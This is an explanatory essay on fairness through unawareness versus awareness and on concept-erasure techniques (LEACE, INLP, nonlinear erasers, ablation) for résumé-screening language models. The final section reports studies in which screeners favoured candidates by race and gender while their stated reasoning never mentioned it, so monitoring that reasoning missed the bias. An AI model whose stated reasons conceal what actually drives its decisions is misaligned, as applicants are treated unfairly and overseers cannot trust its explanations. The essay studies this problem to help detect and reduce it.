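# Erasing a Concept from a Model or Teaching the Model to Use It Well

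## The fairness debate and what it becomes inside a model

A machine-learning model learns from past examples, and some of what it learns is unwelcome. A hiring model, for example, may learn to score women lower because past recruiters did. Its makers can repair it in one of two ways. They can remove the concept of gender from the numbers the model computes between input and output, which researchers call concept erasure, or they can leave it in place and train the model to use it only where appropriate. The choice repeats an older dispute among lawyers, economists and computer scientists about whether making a fair decision requires knowing a person's race or sex or not knowing it.

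Suppose a woman applies for a job as a logistics planner. Her résumé shows six years of work with a year of parental leave in the middle, and the employer runs it through a screener, a model that scores every applicant and passes the top fifth to a human recruiter. The employer has some reason to worry that the screener will put women at a disadvantage. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) recount in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* that Amazon dropped a screener developed on its own hiring history because it had learned to mark down terms and experiences more common among women. One remedy is to hide gender from the screener. This follows from unawareness, the view that a decision is fair when the decider has no access to the protected attribute. The other remedy is to let the screener use gender and teach it when gender matters, for instance that six years with a leave in them may be as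 good a sign of ability as seven without. This follows from awareness, the view that fair treatment can require knowing the attribute, so as to correct for it or respond to real differences.

### The case for not knowing

The argument for unawareness is essentially that information cannot sway a decision if it never reaches the decider. It is a good argument because nobody has to trust the decider's motives. Unawareness is also easy to document. The Alan Turing Institute's catalogue entry *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* notes that a firm can list the attributes it has excluded and give a regulator a clear audit trail.

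Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write the principle as an equation. They split what the decider can see about a person, $x$, into a protected part $x_p$ (race, gender) and the rest, $x_u$, and require of the decision rule $d$ that

$$d(x) = d(x') \quad \text{whenever} \quad x_u = x'_u .$$

Much of American law follows a principle that legal scholars call anti-classification, under which two applicants who differ only in gender, for example, should get the same decision. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) compares two doctrines that grew out of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discriminatory employment decisions. Disparate treatment covers decisions openly based on a protected characteristic, as well as deliberate discrimination through a proxy for one. Disparate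 impact covers neutral-looking practices that unjustifiably harm a group. A screener that cannot see the protected characteristic avoids open disparate treatment by construction, but it can still cause disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a diploma requirement for promotion that never mentioned race, because it shut out many black employees and had little to do with job performance.

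Public bodies face a stricter standard, because courts treat any explicit use of race or sex by government as suspect. In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel cited race-conscious college admissions as a lawful exception. In an expanded version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) note that the Supreme Court has since barred colleges from considering race explicitly, though colleges may consider what an applicant writes about how race affected their life. They argue against blindness on the whole, but acknowledge that race-specific risk tools in medicine could encourage spurious talk of inherent differences between races, and that sex-specific scores in the courts could give the impression that the law holds men and women to different standards.

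### Proxies and misread records

The oldest objection is that deleting an attribute does not hide it, because the data still cont ​ains proxies, which are features that predict the attribute, such as a college attended mostly by one group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, list this among the ways to defeat "fairness through blindness": a firm can delete the field for sex from a social-network profile, but months of online activity may still reveal it. Lipton and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which some computation $g$ recovers gender $a$ from the other features $x$. Any rule $f(x, a)$ can then be rewritten as $f(x, g(x))$, which has no gender input and makes exactly the same decisions. Removing the proxies as well does not help much because, as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out, nearly every variable in common use correlates somewhat with group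 membership, and some of those variables, such as education in hiring, are legitimate grounds for a decision.

In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, Reid and O'Callaghan of the Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit, simulated a pool of job applicants, about 66% of them men. Each applicant had two features, experience and a gender flag, and about a fifth of the pool had been successful in the simulated past. A logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, turned into a probability) predicted those outcomes with 77% accuracy on applicants it had not seen in training, and women made up 27% of the people it selected. When they deleted the gender flag and retrained the model, accuracy fell to 74% and the share of women among those selected fell to 17%.

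Part of the explanation is that experience alone predicted gender with 66% weighted accuracy, so the second model still had information about gender. The second model also lost a way to correct for differences in experience. Suitable women in the data tended to have less experience than suitable men, and the model with the gender flag compensated by giving being male a *negative* weight. Without the flag, the model had to apply the same relationship between experience and suitability to everyone, which undervalued women, including applicants like the logistics planner with the year of leave.

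Reid and O'Callaghan chose the relationships in their data, so their example proves that blinding can backfire but not how often it does. They acknowledge that deletion makes outcomes fairer in some cases. "Accuracy" here means agreement with past hiring decisions, which may have been biased, so the three-point drop does not necessarily mean worse judgments of merit.

The evidence that a blind rule can misjudge a group is firmer in criminal justice, where the data are real. American courts use a risk score called COMPAS, which doesn't take sex into account, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended. About 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with the same score. Women at seven reoffended about as often as men at five, and this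 two-point difference held across the whole range of scores. A judge who detains everybody at seven or above therefore holds women to a harsher standard than men, even without considering their sex. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason, and its Supreme Court has approved the practice on the grounds that it promotes accuracy.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove a general version. Let $r(x)$ be a person's risk given everything visible about them, and $\rho(x)$ the risk given everything except the protected attributes. If people with the same $\rho$ differ in $r$, then, under mild conditions, no blind policy gives the best results obtainable. They add that the loss can be smaller than one might expect. One weakness of the recidivism case is that "reoffending" in such data usually means a new arrest or conviction. If police were more lenient with women, that would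 explain some of the gap between men's and women's recorded rates. This is a known problem with race too. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite differences in how often black and white Americans are arrested and convicted for the same low-level offences.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a preference for fairness should change how one uses a prediction, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups, but never the prediction itself. In their college admissions data, including race could improve both equity and efficiency. Lipton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by simulating a hiring model that could not see gender when it made decisions but was pushed in training to hire men and women at similar rates. It did so by using hair length, which hurt some short-haired women and helped some long-haired men.

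The name "awareness" comes from Dwork and colleagues, who meant something more exact by it than letting the decider see the attribute. They require that similar people be treated similarly, with similarity defined for the task at hand. If $M(x)$ stands for the chances of each outcome that person $x$ faces, and $\delta(x, y)$ for the distance between two people as far as this task goes, then

$$D\big(M(x), M(y)\big) \le \delta(x, y),$$

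where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of chances are. All the awareness is in $\delta$. Somebody has to decide that six years with a leave and seven years without are close together, and Dwork and colleagues imagine a regulator or a civil rights organisation proposing the measure in public. They concede that getting hold of it is one of the hardest parts of their scheme. Anyone who wants to teach a model when gender matters inherits that difficulty.

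### From a column to a representation

In all these examples, gender is a column in a table, and deleting it takes one line of code. A screener built on a language model has no such column, because its input is the text of the résumé.

A language model splits text into short pieces and assigns each piece a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer computes new lists from the previous layer's, combining information from different parts of the text, and the last layer produces a score or the next word. The lists at a given layer are the model's representation of the input at that layer. Each list usually has thousands of numbers, and a single number seldom means anything a person could name.

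Concepts often show up as directions instead. In a toy model that represents each résumé with two numbers, women's résumés might average (3, 4) and men's (1, 4). Subtracting the men's average from the women's gives the direction (2, 0). Moving a representation in this direction makes it look more like a woman's résumé and less like a man's. To measure how far along it our applicant lies, we multiply each number in her representation by the matching number in the direction and add the results. If her representation is (2.9, 5), this gives 2 × 2.9 + 0 × 5 = 5.8. The same calculation gives 4 for the point halfway between the two averages, so she falls on the women's side.

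That calculation is a linear probe. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labeled examples to predict a concept from a representation. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum, $q(z) = \langle z, v \rangle + b$, where $z$ is the representation, $v$ is the direction and $b$ is a constant. In the toy case, $b$ is −4 and the applicant scores 1.8. If a probe does well on new résumés, gender can be read from that layer.

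Language models can generally infer an applicant's gender from a résumé that never states it. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 neutral résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore, then made 4,000 variants that had no names and differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Language models asked to guess the applicant's gender reached F1 scores of 0.911 to 0.980, where F1 combines the rates of missed cases and false alarms and 1 is perfect. Building custom PCs was a cue for a man, and baking pastries for a woman. The scores were high partly because Tan and colleagues picked the hobbies from common stereotypes. The 18 models they tested also tended to favour résumés with the markers of Chinese and Caucasian men, although the qualifications were the same.

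Without planting any stereotypes, Leininger and colleagues gave language models 30 real, anonymous applicant profiles, paired each with 40 names, and had the models write German résumés. They then removed the names, neutralised gendered word forms, and trained a simple word-weighting classifier on the remaining text. The classifier recovered the gender of the deleted name with 82.5% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 67.0% for the smaller Qwen3-8B, compared with 50% for guessing. The most reliable clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist that Germans often choose to be inclusive. The models used it more for women. The classifier could barely recover ethnicity. Leininger and colleagues note that a recoverable gender is a precondition for discrimination, not proof of it.

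Human-written text leaks less information about gender, at least in the one comparable case. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports 63% accuracy in predicting gender from letters for a medical residency programme with explicit gender markers removed, and still 60% with the most telling words removed as well.

Removing gendered words from a language model's input is therefore a weak form of unawareness, because the model's layers still infer gender from hobbies and turns of phrase. Concept erasure is attractive mainly because it deletes gender from the representation after that inference has happened, so it can catch combinations of clues that no editor would think to remove. But it is less exact than deleting a gender column from a table. The direction that represents gender is estimated from labelled examples, and erasing it guarantees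 only that predictors of a specified kind can no longer read the concept. Later layers may also draw on the hobbies, which are still in the text, and the model may need the erased direction to write "she" in a reference letter.

### Encoding, reliance and three requirements

A successful probe shows that a representation encodes gender, meaning that gender can be read from it, whether or not the model uses it. A model relies on gender if changing gender and nothing else would change its output. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, illustrates the difference with a résumé screener, which may represent the applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it. The paper adds that an outside reader of the résumé can't tell whether the screener relies on gender, because reliance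 is a property of the model's computation.

In the toy model, suppose the screener's score is ten times the second number. The applicant, at (2.9, 5), gets 50. Changing her first number to 1, the men's average, leaves her score at 50, so this screener encodes gender but does not rely on it. Now suppose the score is ten times the second number minus three times the first. She gets 41.3, and the same change would raise her score to 47. A probe would give the same reading for both screeners. Probe accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence of discrimination, and a model can be made fair, in this sense, without changing what a probe can read.

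One can therefore ask three different things of a model.

1. The concept is absent: no predictor of a stated kind can read it from the representation.
2. The concept is present but does not affect the output.
3. The concept affects the output only where it should.

Erasure aims at absence, which is unawareness carried inside the model. Oddly, the equation for anti-classification expresses the second requirement, that decisions not depend on the concept. It constrains decisions without restricting what information is available when making them. So does the version in the survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), which requires a model to give the same output whether or not the input includes the social group. The distinction doesn't matter for a table, since the easy way to make sure a rule ignores a column is to delete the column. But a network can contain a concept without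 using it, so training a model to keep a concept without relying on it becomes a separate option.

That option still allows the applicant's record to be misread. If the toy model's second number stood for years of uninterrupted work, a score of ten times that number would not use gender at all and would still undervalue the applicant, for the same reason the Gradient Institute's blind model did. A stricter requirement could also bar the score from using anything gender has influenced, but that would leave very little to base a decision on. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, one strict rule of this type, applied to race and test scores in admissions, forces a college to admit every applicant with the same probability.

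The third requirement, awareness, covers cases where ignoring the group is a mistake. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the examples of a synagogue, which may consider religion when it hires an executive director, and the American draft, which applies only to men. They found that 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks reward a model for treating all groups alike, so most testing of language models does not account for such cases. Awareness is the hardest of the three requirements to write down, because somebody must specify when a model should consider the group, much as somebody had to supply $\delta$ for Dwork and colleagues.

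### Where the comparison is loose

The fairness debate developed around classifiers that take one table of inputs and make one decision. A language model has many layers, and gender may be absent at one layer and readable at the next, so the claim that a model is unaware of gender is only definite for a specified layer and kind of probe. Erasing one applicant's gender also leaves intact what the model learned about gender in general from its training text. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) goes further, arguing that fairness through unawareness is impossible for such models because their training data are so unstructured. That seems right for the whole model, but less clearly right for a single score computed from a single layer, which may be all that an employer using a screening model needs.

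The general-purpose model that scores the planner's résumé may also draft her interview invitation and translate her references. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* argues that different uses and populations bring different fairness requirements. Deleting a column from a hiring table harms at most the hiring decision, but deleting a direction from a layer of a shared model affects every task that uses that layer, including those where gender is legitimately useful.

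## How to erase a concept

To erase gender from a layer, an engineer needs a collection of résumés, a gender label for each, and the model's representations of them at that layer. A fitting procedure uses these to produce a function $r$, which takes a representation $x$ and returns an altered one that the rest of the model uses. Procedures differ in which predictors they prevent from detecting gender and in how much other information they destroy. The engineer must still decide which layer and which tokens (short pieces of text) to edit, whose labels to trust, and how many examples are enough.

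### Mean-difference projection

The simplest eraser needs only averages. Write $\delta$ for the women's mean representation minus the men's, and $\mu$ for the overall mean. The eraser measures how far $x$ lies from $\mu$ along $\delta$ and subtracts that part:

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top (x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \delta}\,\delta .$$

Here $\delta^\top x$ is the same multiply-and-add calculation as in a linear probe. In the toy résumé model, women averaged (3, 4) and men (1, 4), so $\delta$ is (2, 0) and, with equal numbers of each, $\mu$ is (2, 4). The logistics planner at (2.9, 5) and a man at (1, 5) both move to (2, 5). The screener that subtracted three times the first number used to give her 41.3 and him 47, and now gives them both 44. The simplest version of the method leaves out $\mu$ and moves them both to (0, 5). This also treats them equally, but every score is six points higher than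 in the version with $\mu$, which matters if the employer has a fixed pass mark.

Averages are easy to estimate, so this eraser needs less data than the others. Which tokens to edit is less obvious, because a résumé has hundreds. The engineer can edit each one, or edit a single list of numbers that summarises the document, such as the average over its tokens. Editing the summary is enough for a screener that scores only the summary. A model that writes text draws on all the tokens, so editing just one leaves gender readable from its neighbours.

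After the projection, both groups have the same mean. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that this is enough to prevent any linear probe from telling the groups apart.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Before that proof, a popular approach was to train a classifier and remove whatever it used. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which dates from 2020, trains a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ to predict gender. It then replaces each representation by

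$$x - \frac{\theta^\top x}{\theta^\top\theta}\,\theta ,$$

a step that Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, derive as a special case of their own method. That classifier now gives everyone the same reading. The engineer trains a new one on what is left, removes its direction as well, and carries on until a fresh classifier does no better than guessing.

INLP removes more than necessary because a classifier's weights generally don't point along $\delta$. The classifier gives less weight to a number that varies a lot for reasons other than gender. Take a second toy model in which the groups differ by $\delta = (1, 1)$, the two numbers are uncorrelated, and their variances are 2 and 1. A classifier fitted by least squares weights each number by its difference divided by its variance, which gives the direction (1, 2). Removing that direction leaves the group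 means differing by (0.4, −0.2). A second classifier detects this remaining difference, and removing its direction too leaves nothing of the two-dimensional representation, whereas mean-difference projection would have removed only one dimension.

INLP also removes more than necessary from full-size models. Belrose and colleagues tried to erase part of speech (18 labels, such as noun and verb) from BERT, an early Google language model with 768 numbers per token. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common label. Their own method removed only the 17 dimensions that 18 labels require. Iskander and colleagues also point to earlier work showing that each round of INLP shrinks the representations, eventually to zero. So if a model performs worse after INLP, it is hard to know whether the cause is the loss of the concept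 or of the other 343 dimensions.

### LEACE

Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, rests on a theorem. For a binary concept, these two statements are equivalent:

1. No linear predictor $b + w^\top x$ achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss (this is linear guardedness).
2. The two groups have the same mean representation.

Equal means imply guardedness because the average of a convex loss over a set of predictions is never lower than the loss at their average. A linear predictor's average prediction for women is its prediction at the women's mean, so its average loss over women is at least the loss at that prediction. The same is true for men. If the two means are equal, the predictor does no better than predicting that one value for everybody.

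To prove the converse, we start from the best constant guess under logarithmic loss and add small weights $w$. If $p$ is the share of women, the loss changes at the rate $-p(1-p)\,w^\top\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, small weights in the direction of $\delta$ lower the loss, so the constant guess was not the best available.

Accuracy is not a convex loss, so a linear classifier can still beat chance on a guarded concept. If three women have readings of −1, −1 and 2, and three men have 1, 1 and −2, both groups average zero, but a cut-off at zero classifies four of the six correctly. Belrose and colleagues also prove that a concept is guarded exactly when every linear score has the same average in each group. A screener whose last step is a weighted sum of the erased layer would therefore give women and men equal average scores. It could still pass them at different rates, because the employer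 takes the top fifth and one group's scores may be more spread out.

Many functions equalise the means. LEACE is the one that changes the representations least, in average squared distance, among all those that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. For a binary concept it is

$$r(x) = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Like mean-difference projection, it moves every point along $\delta$. Only the distance differs.

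In the second toy model, $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and $\delta = (1,1)$. Consider a résumé with $x-\mu = (2,0)$. The numerator is ½ × 2 + 1 × 0 = 1 and the denominator is ½ + 1 = 1.5, so LEACE subtracts two thirds of $\delta$ and leaves (1.33, −0.67). Orthogonal projection, which the mean-difference method uses, subtracts all of $\delta$ and leaves (1, −1). Averaged over all résumés, the squared change is $\delta^\top\delta/(\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta) = 2/1.5 = 1.33$ for LEACE and $\delta^\top\Sigma\delta/\delta^\top\delta = 3/2 = 1.50$ for orthogonal projection. LEACE makes a smaller change because it gives less weight to the first number, which varies more for reasons unrelated to gender and is therefore weaker evidence of the applicant's gender.

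The difference can be much larger in real models. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, an orthogonal method that also omits $\mu$ damaged the model's predictions about two and a half times as much as LEACE did. Two later variants, SPLINCE and task-conditional LEACE, also take the model's main task into account.

The eraser can make an even smaller change if it is given each applicant's gender at the moment of use. This version, called Oracle LEACE, replaces the group's mean with the overall mean. In the second toy model, with equal groups, the average squared change drops to 0.5. Oracle LEACE erases gender with the smallest change, but it requires knowing each applicant's gender, which is a drawback for anyone who chose erasure to avoid collecting that information. Ordinary LEACE needs gender labels only for fitting.

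The main test of LEACE used Bias in Bios, a collection of short online biographies labelled with a binary gender and one of 28 professions. Belrose and colleagues edited only BERT's last-layer representation of a special token at the start of the text, which serves as a summary of the text. Afterwards, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Within a profession such as surgery, the profession classifier correctly identified different shares of the women and the men, and the typical gap between those shares fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

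When they refitted the profession classifier to the erased representations, however, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap went back up to 0.158. This can happen because LEACE equalises the averages over all biographies but not within each profession, so a refitted classifier can use any differences that remain among the surgeons, for example.

The choice of layer should be tested by experiment. Erasing part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time barely hurt its word predictions until layer 8, and hurt them most at layer 11, although linear probes predict part of speech best from earlier layers. Editing the layer where a probe does best may therefore change little. LEACE also has to estimate a covariance for every pair of numbers in a representation, which takes many more examples than estimating a mean. For their language-model experiments, Belrose and colleagues fitted it on about four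 million tokens. Tagging software supplied the part-of-speech labels, so its mistakes became part of the definition of the concept.

### Nonlinear erasers

A predictor with curved boundaries can still recover a concept after the group means have been made equal. Iskander and colleagues applied INLP to GloVe word vectors, an older kind of representation with one list of numbers per word, and then tried to predict whether each word was male-biased or female-biased. A linear classifier reached 55% accuracy, and a nonlinear one reached 94%. To defeat every predictor, an eraser must make the whole distribution of representations the same for both groups, including its spread, clusters and correlations.

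Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, pursue this by density matching. Their method, LEOPARD, is still an orthogonal projection, but it chooses which $r$ dimensions to keep by minimising a distance between the two groups' distributions after projection:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the representations of two women, $y$ and $y'$ are those of two men, and $k$ is a similarity measure that decreases as two representations get farther apart. If pairs within a group are on average no more alike than pairs across groups, the distance between the groups' distributions is zero. With a suitable $k$, this happens only when the distributions are identical. In practice, strong linear signals are hard to remove with this method, so the better version first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE.

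The user has to choose $r$, the number of dimensions to keep, and reducing it can remove other useful information along with the concept. On the biographies, BERT's original representations gave 99.4% accuracy for gender and 80.0% for profession. With 150 of the 768 dimensions left, a small neural network recovered gender with 55.9% accuracy, against 53.5% for always guessing the larger group, and profession accuracy fell to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions left, gender and profession accuracy were both 54.1%. Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest setting a limit on how well a probe may recover the concept and keeping the largest $r$ that stays within it. The method handles only concepts with separate categories, and for the biographies they compared at least 8,192 examples at a time, because the distance is hard to estimate from small batches.

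A more ambitious approach appeared in October 2026. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train a conditional autoencoder, a pair of networks of which the first compresses a representation and the second rebuilds it. The encoder turns $x$ into a code $z = e(x)$. The decoder receives $z$ together with the gender label $c$ and tries to reproduce $x$. Training minimises

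$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - d(e(x),c)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(x),c),$$

where HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence that, like the density-matching distance, is zero only when there is none. The design is neat. Because the decoder gets the gender label for free, the code doesn't have to carry it, but it must carry everything else or the reconstruction will suffer.

The guarantee assumes that each representation is a function $f(U, C)$ of the concept $C$ and everything else $U$, that different pairs $(U, C)$ always produce different representations, and that $U$ and $C$ are statistically independent. Under these assumptions, if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is exactly independent of $C$, no predictor of any kind can recover the concept from the code, and no other concept-free code computed from $x$ retains more information. Simai and colleagues do not prove that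 training reaches this ideal end point.

I expect the independence assumption to fail first in hiring, and the planner's own résumé already violates it.

Parental leave belongs to $U$ because it is a fact about a career, but it also predicts $C$ because it is more common among women. No eraser can keep all the information about leave and also hide gender. Simai and colleagues simulated this conflict by making one of three background quantities steadily more entangled with the concept. Throughout the simulation, the concept could be predicted from the code no better than chance. The code gradually lost the information about the entangled quantity but kept almost all the information about the other two.

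On the biographies, with BERT, a five-layer neural network recovered gender from the code with about 56% accuracy, while profession accuracy was about 74%. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy was about 61% with Obliviator, the strongest earlier method, even though it used profession labels and the autoencoder did not. These figures come from the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run may do somewhat worse. The code also still depends to some extent on the erased concept. On tweets labelled by dialect, a stricter statistical test found no link between code and label in any of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, but it found one in 10 to 13 of 20 samples of 5,000.

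Training requires only concept labels and used batches of 16,384 examples. Simai and colleagues encoded BERT's summary token and, for the other language models, an average over tokens. The resulting code has 512 numbers and is not a BERT representation, so BERT's later layers cannot use it, but an employer can still train a new screener on the codes. Putting the result back into a language model requires running the decoder, and the errors add up. When Simai and colleagues did this at every step of text generation, with toxicity as the concept, the output was unusable. A version that decoded without changing the concept failed in the same way.

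*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) gets a similar result without training a network by gradient descent. It predicts which group a representation belongs to, then applies a reversible transformation fitted to that group. The transformations map both groups onto the same bell-shaped distribution. On the biographies, profession accuracy was 70.2%, and probes for gender did about as well as guessing. Like Oracle LEACE, the method has to determine the applicant's gender to hide it, and a misclassified applicant gets the wrong transformation.

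No method is guaranteed to prevent every predictor from recovering the concept on real data. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can guarantee this without destroying the representation or knowing in detail how the data arose. They point out that, in the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find it.

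### Neuron ablation

Ablation removes single units, meaning individual numbers inside the network, where projection removes directions. The engineer first ranks the units by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributes to the output. A common estimate is

$$(a'_j - a_j)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j},$$

where $s$ is the score, $a_j$ is the unit's current value and $a'_j$ is the value to compare it with. For gender, the two values can come from a pair of résumés that differ only in the applicant's gender. In the first toy model, the planner's first number is 2.9, the men's average is 1 and the slope of the score is −3, so the attribution is (1 − 2.9) × (−3) = 5.7. That is exactly the difference between 41.3 and 47. In a real network the slope changes along the way and the estimate is rougher, so it is worth ablating the top-ranked units to check. A probe ranks units by how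 well they encode gender, whereas this ranking is about reliance.

The engineer then fixes the chosen units at zero or at their average. Zero ablation turns the planner's (2.9, 5) into (0, 5), but no typical résumé in the toy model has a first number near zero. Later layers may work badly on this unfamiliar input, and it is easy to mistake that damage for the effect of removing gender. Mean ablation gives (2, 5), a more ordinary input, but the engineer must decide which texts and token positions to average over.

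Mean ablation of one unit is the same as a centred projection along that unit's axis. The theorem behind LEACE therefore implies that ablation works against linear probes exactly when every remaining unit has the same average for women and men. In the first toy model, ablating one unit achieves this. In the second, where $\delta$ is (1, 1), both units carry gender. Ablating one leaves gender readable from the other, and ablating both erases the whole representation, whereas a projection would keep half of it.

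Erasure also has side effects, because a single unit in a trained network commonly responds to several unrelated things, perhaps female names, nursing vocabulary and the past tense. Fixing the unit's value removes its contribution to all of them, in every text. Ablating more units makes the erasure more thorough but adds to this damage. Attribution on résumés doesn't reveal the damage, because it measures only the units' effect on the résumé score.

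### Traces in the projected data

Publishing a firm's résumé representations with gender erased is riskier than using the same eraser inside a model. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, proved that fitting mean-difference projection on a whole dataset and then applying it to that same dataset re-encodes the labels in another form.

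After the projection, both groups have exactly the same mean. If that mean is 0 and one of five women has a value of 4, the other four average −1. When she is held out, she is closer to the men's mean of 0 than to the remaining women's mean. The same happens to everyone who isn't exactly at the shared mean, so a classifier that assigns each held-out person to the group with the nearer mean gets all of them wrong. Someone who knows this can reverse the classifier's answers and get them all right.

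Johansson found similar effects with INLP on product reviews labelled positive or negative. Cross-validated accuracy at predicting the erased label fell far below chance, and reviews tended to have neighbours with the opposite label. An algorithm that groups *dissimilar* items together often reconstructed the original labels perfectly, especially when the representations had many more dimensions than there were reviews. It could do so even for random data that originally contained no information about the labels.

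A probe score well below chance on such data is therefore a sign of leakage, though it is easy to mistake for especially thorough erasure. Group-level distances are also unreliable. In Johansson's experiments, the distance that density matching minimises kept falling while the labels became easier to recover. The remedy is to fit the eraser on one set of examples and apply it to another, as happens anyway when a screener processes new applicants.

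### Concepts with no "absent" state

For some concepts, it is clear what erasure should achieve. Erasing dizziness from the representation of a patient's message means making it look like one from a patient who isn't dizzy, but there is no comparable target for gender. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for methods that explain how much a concept affects a model's output, with datasets on diseases, CVs and violence at work. It applies LEACE only to the disease data, because there erasing a concept is well defined as its absence. Even on this data, LEACE predicted poorly how the models' outputs would change if a symptom changed. It scored 0.46 at ranking the effects of different changes, where 1 is perfect and the best method scored 0.75.

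LEACE moves both groups' means to the overall mean, which depends on who is in the data, not to a state where the concept is absent. In the first toy model, with equal numbers of women and men, the planner moves to (2, 5) and scores 44. If three quarters of the résumés used for fitting came from men, the overall mean would be (1.5, 4), and she would move to (1.5, 5) and score 45.5. Every other applicant's score would shift by the same amount, so the ranking would stay the same in this linear screener, but more people would clear a fixed pass mark. In a network with nonlinear later layers, the ranking could change too. The engineer who assembles the fitting data is therefore choosing what a "genderless" applicant looks like, perhaps without noticing. A variant called affine concept editing makes where the means are moved an explicit choice.

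## A case where erasing worked: race and gender in hiring

The best practical evidence for erasure comes from applying affine concept editing to models that screen résumés. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that telling a model to ignore race and gender doesn't reliably prevent bias. They removed most of the bias by editing the model's representations instead.

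Karvonen and Marks ran their main test on 111 real résumés from the information technology sector. They gave each résumé names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman, left the rest unchanged, and asked a language model whether to interview the candidate. Any gap in interview rates between groups must therefore come from the names and pronouns. One decision changes a group's rate by about half a percentage point, so a one-point gap reflects only about two decisions.

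### Instructions that stopped working

Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The mildest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another forbade the model to favour or penalise historically disadvantaged groups and warned of legal consequences. A third told it to check job requirements for hidden assumptions. The longest was a short essay on neutral hiring.

With a bare prompt, these instructions seemed to work. Four open-weight models (whose internals anyone can download and edit) had racial gaps of under 2 points, averaged over the instructions. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from about 2 points to almost 12, and gaps for single combinations of model and instruction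 reached 15. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Even under the instruction that forbade favouritism in either direction, Gemini selected 53% of the Black candidates and 42% of the White ones for interviews.

The gaps favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men, though the gender gap was usually smaller. Meta's page contains some language about diversity, but deleting it made little difference. The gaps more likely come from post-training, when developers train a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten models before and after this stage and found that the advantages for female and Black candidates grew roughly fivefold.

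Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer mostly closed the racial gap in the Meta test, although GPT-4o's gap stayed near 4 points. The gaps came back when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a rationale tended to increase bias on their anonymised Singaporean résumés, so asking for reasoning is not a dependable remedy.

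The models' reasoning did not reveal the problem either. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case where a model gave race or gender as a reason. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed. It accepted "Tamika Williams" as an experienced engineer whose government background would transfer to the private sector, but rejected "Todd Baker" with the same résumé, partly because of that background.

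*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) reused the résumé data with seven models that reasoned before answering. The bias ran in the same direction, with smaller gaps of 3 to 5 points, and most models seldom mentioned it. Grok 4.1 Fast was an exception, bringing up race in 67.5% of its responses on one race-related concept, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Monitoring the reasoning might catch some biased screeners, but an employer couldn't count on it.

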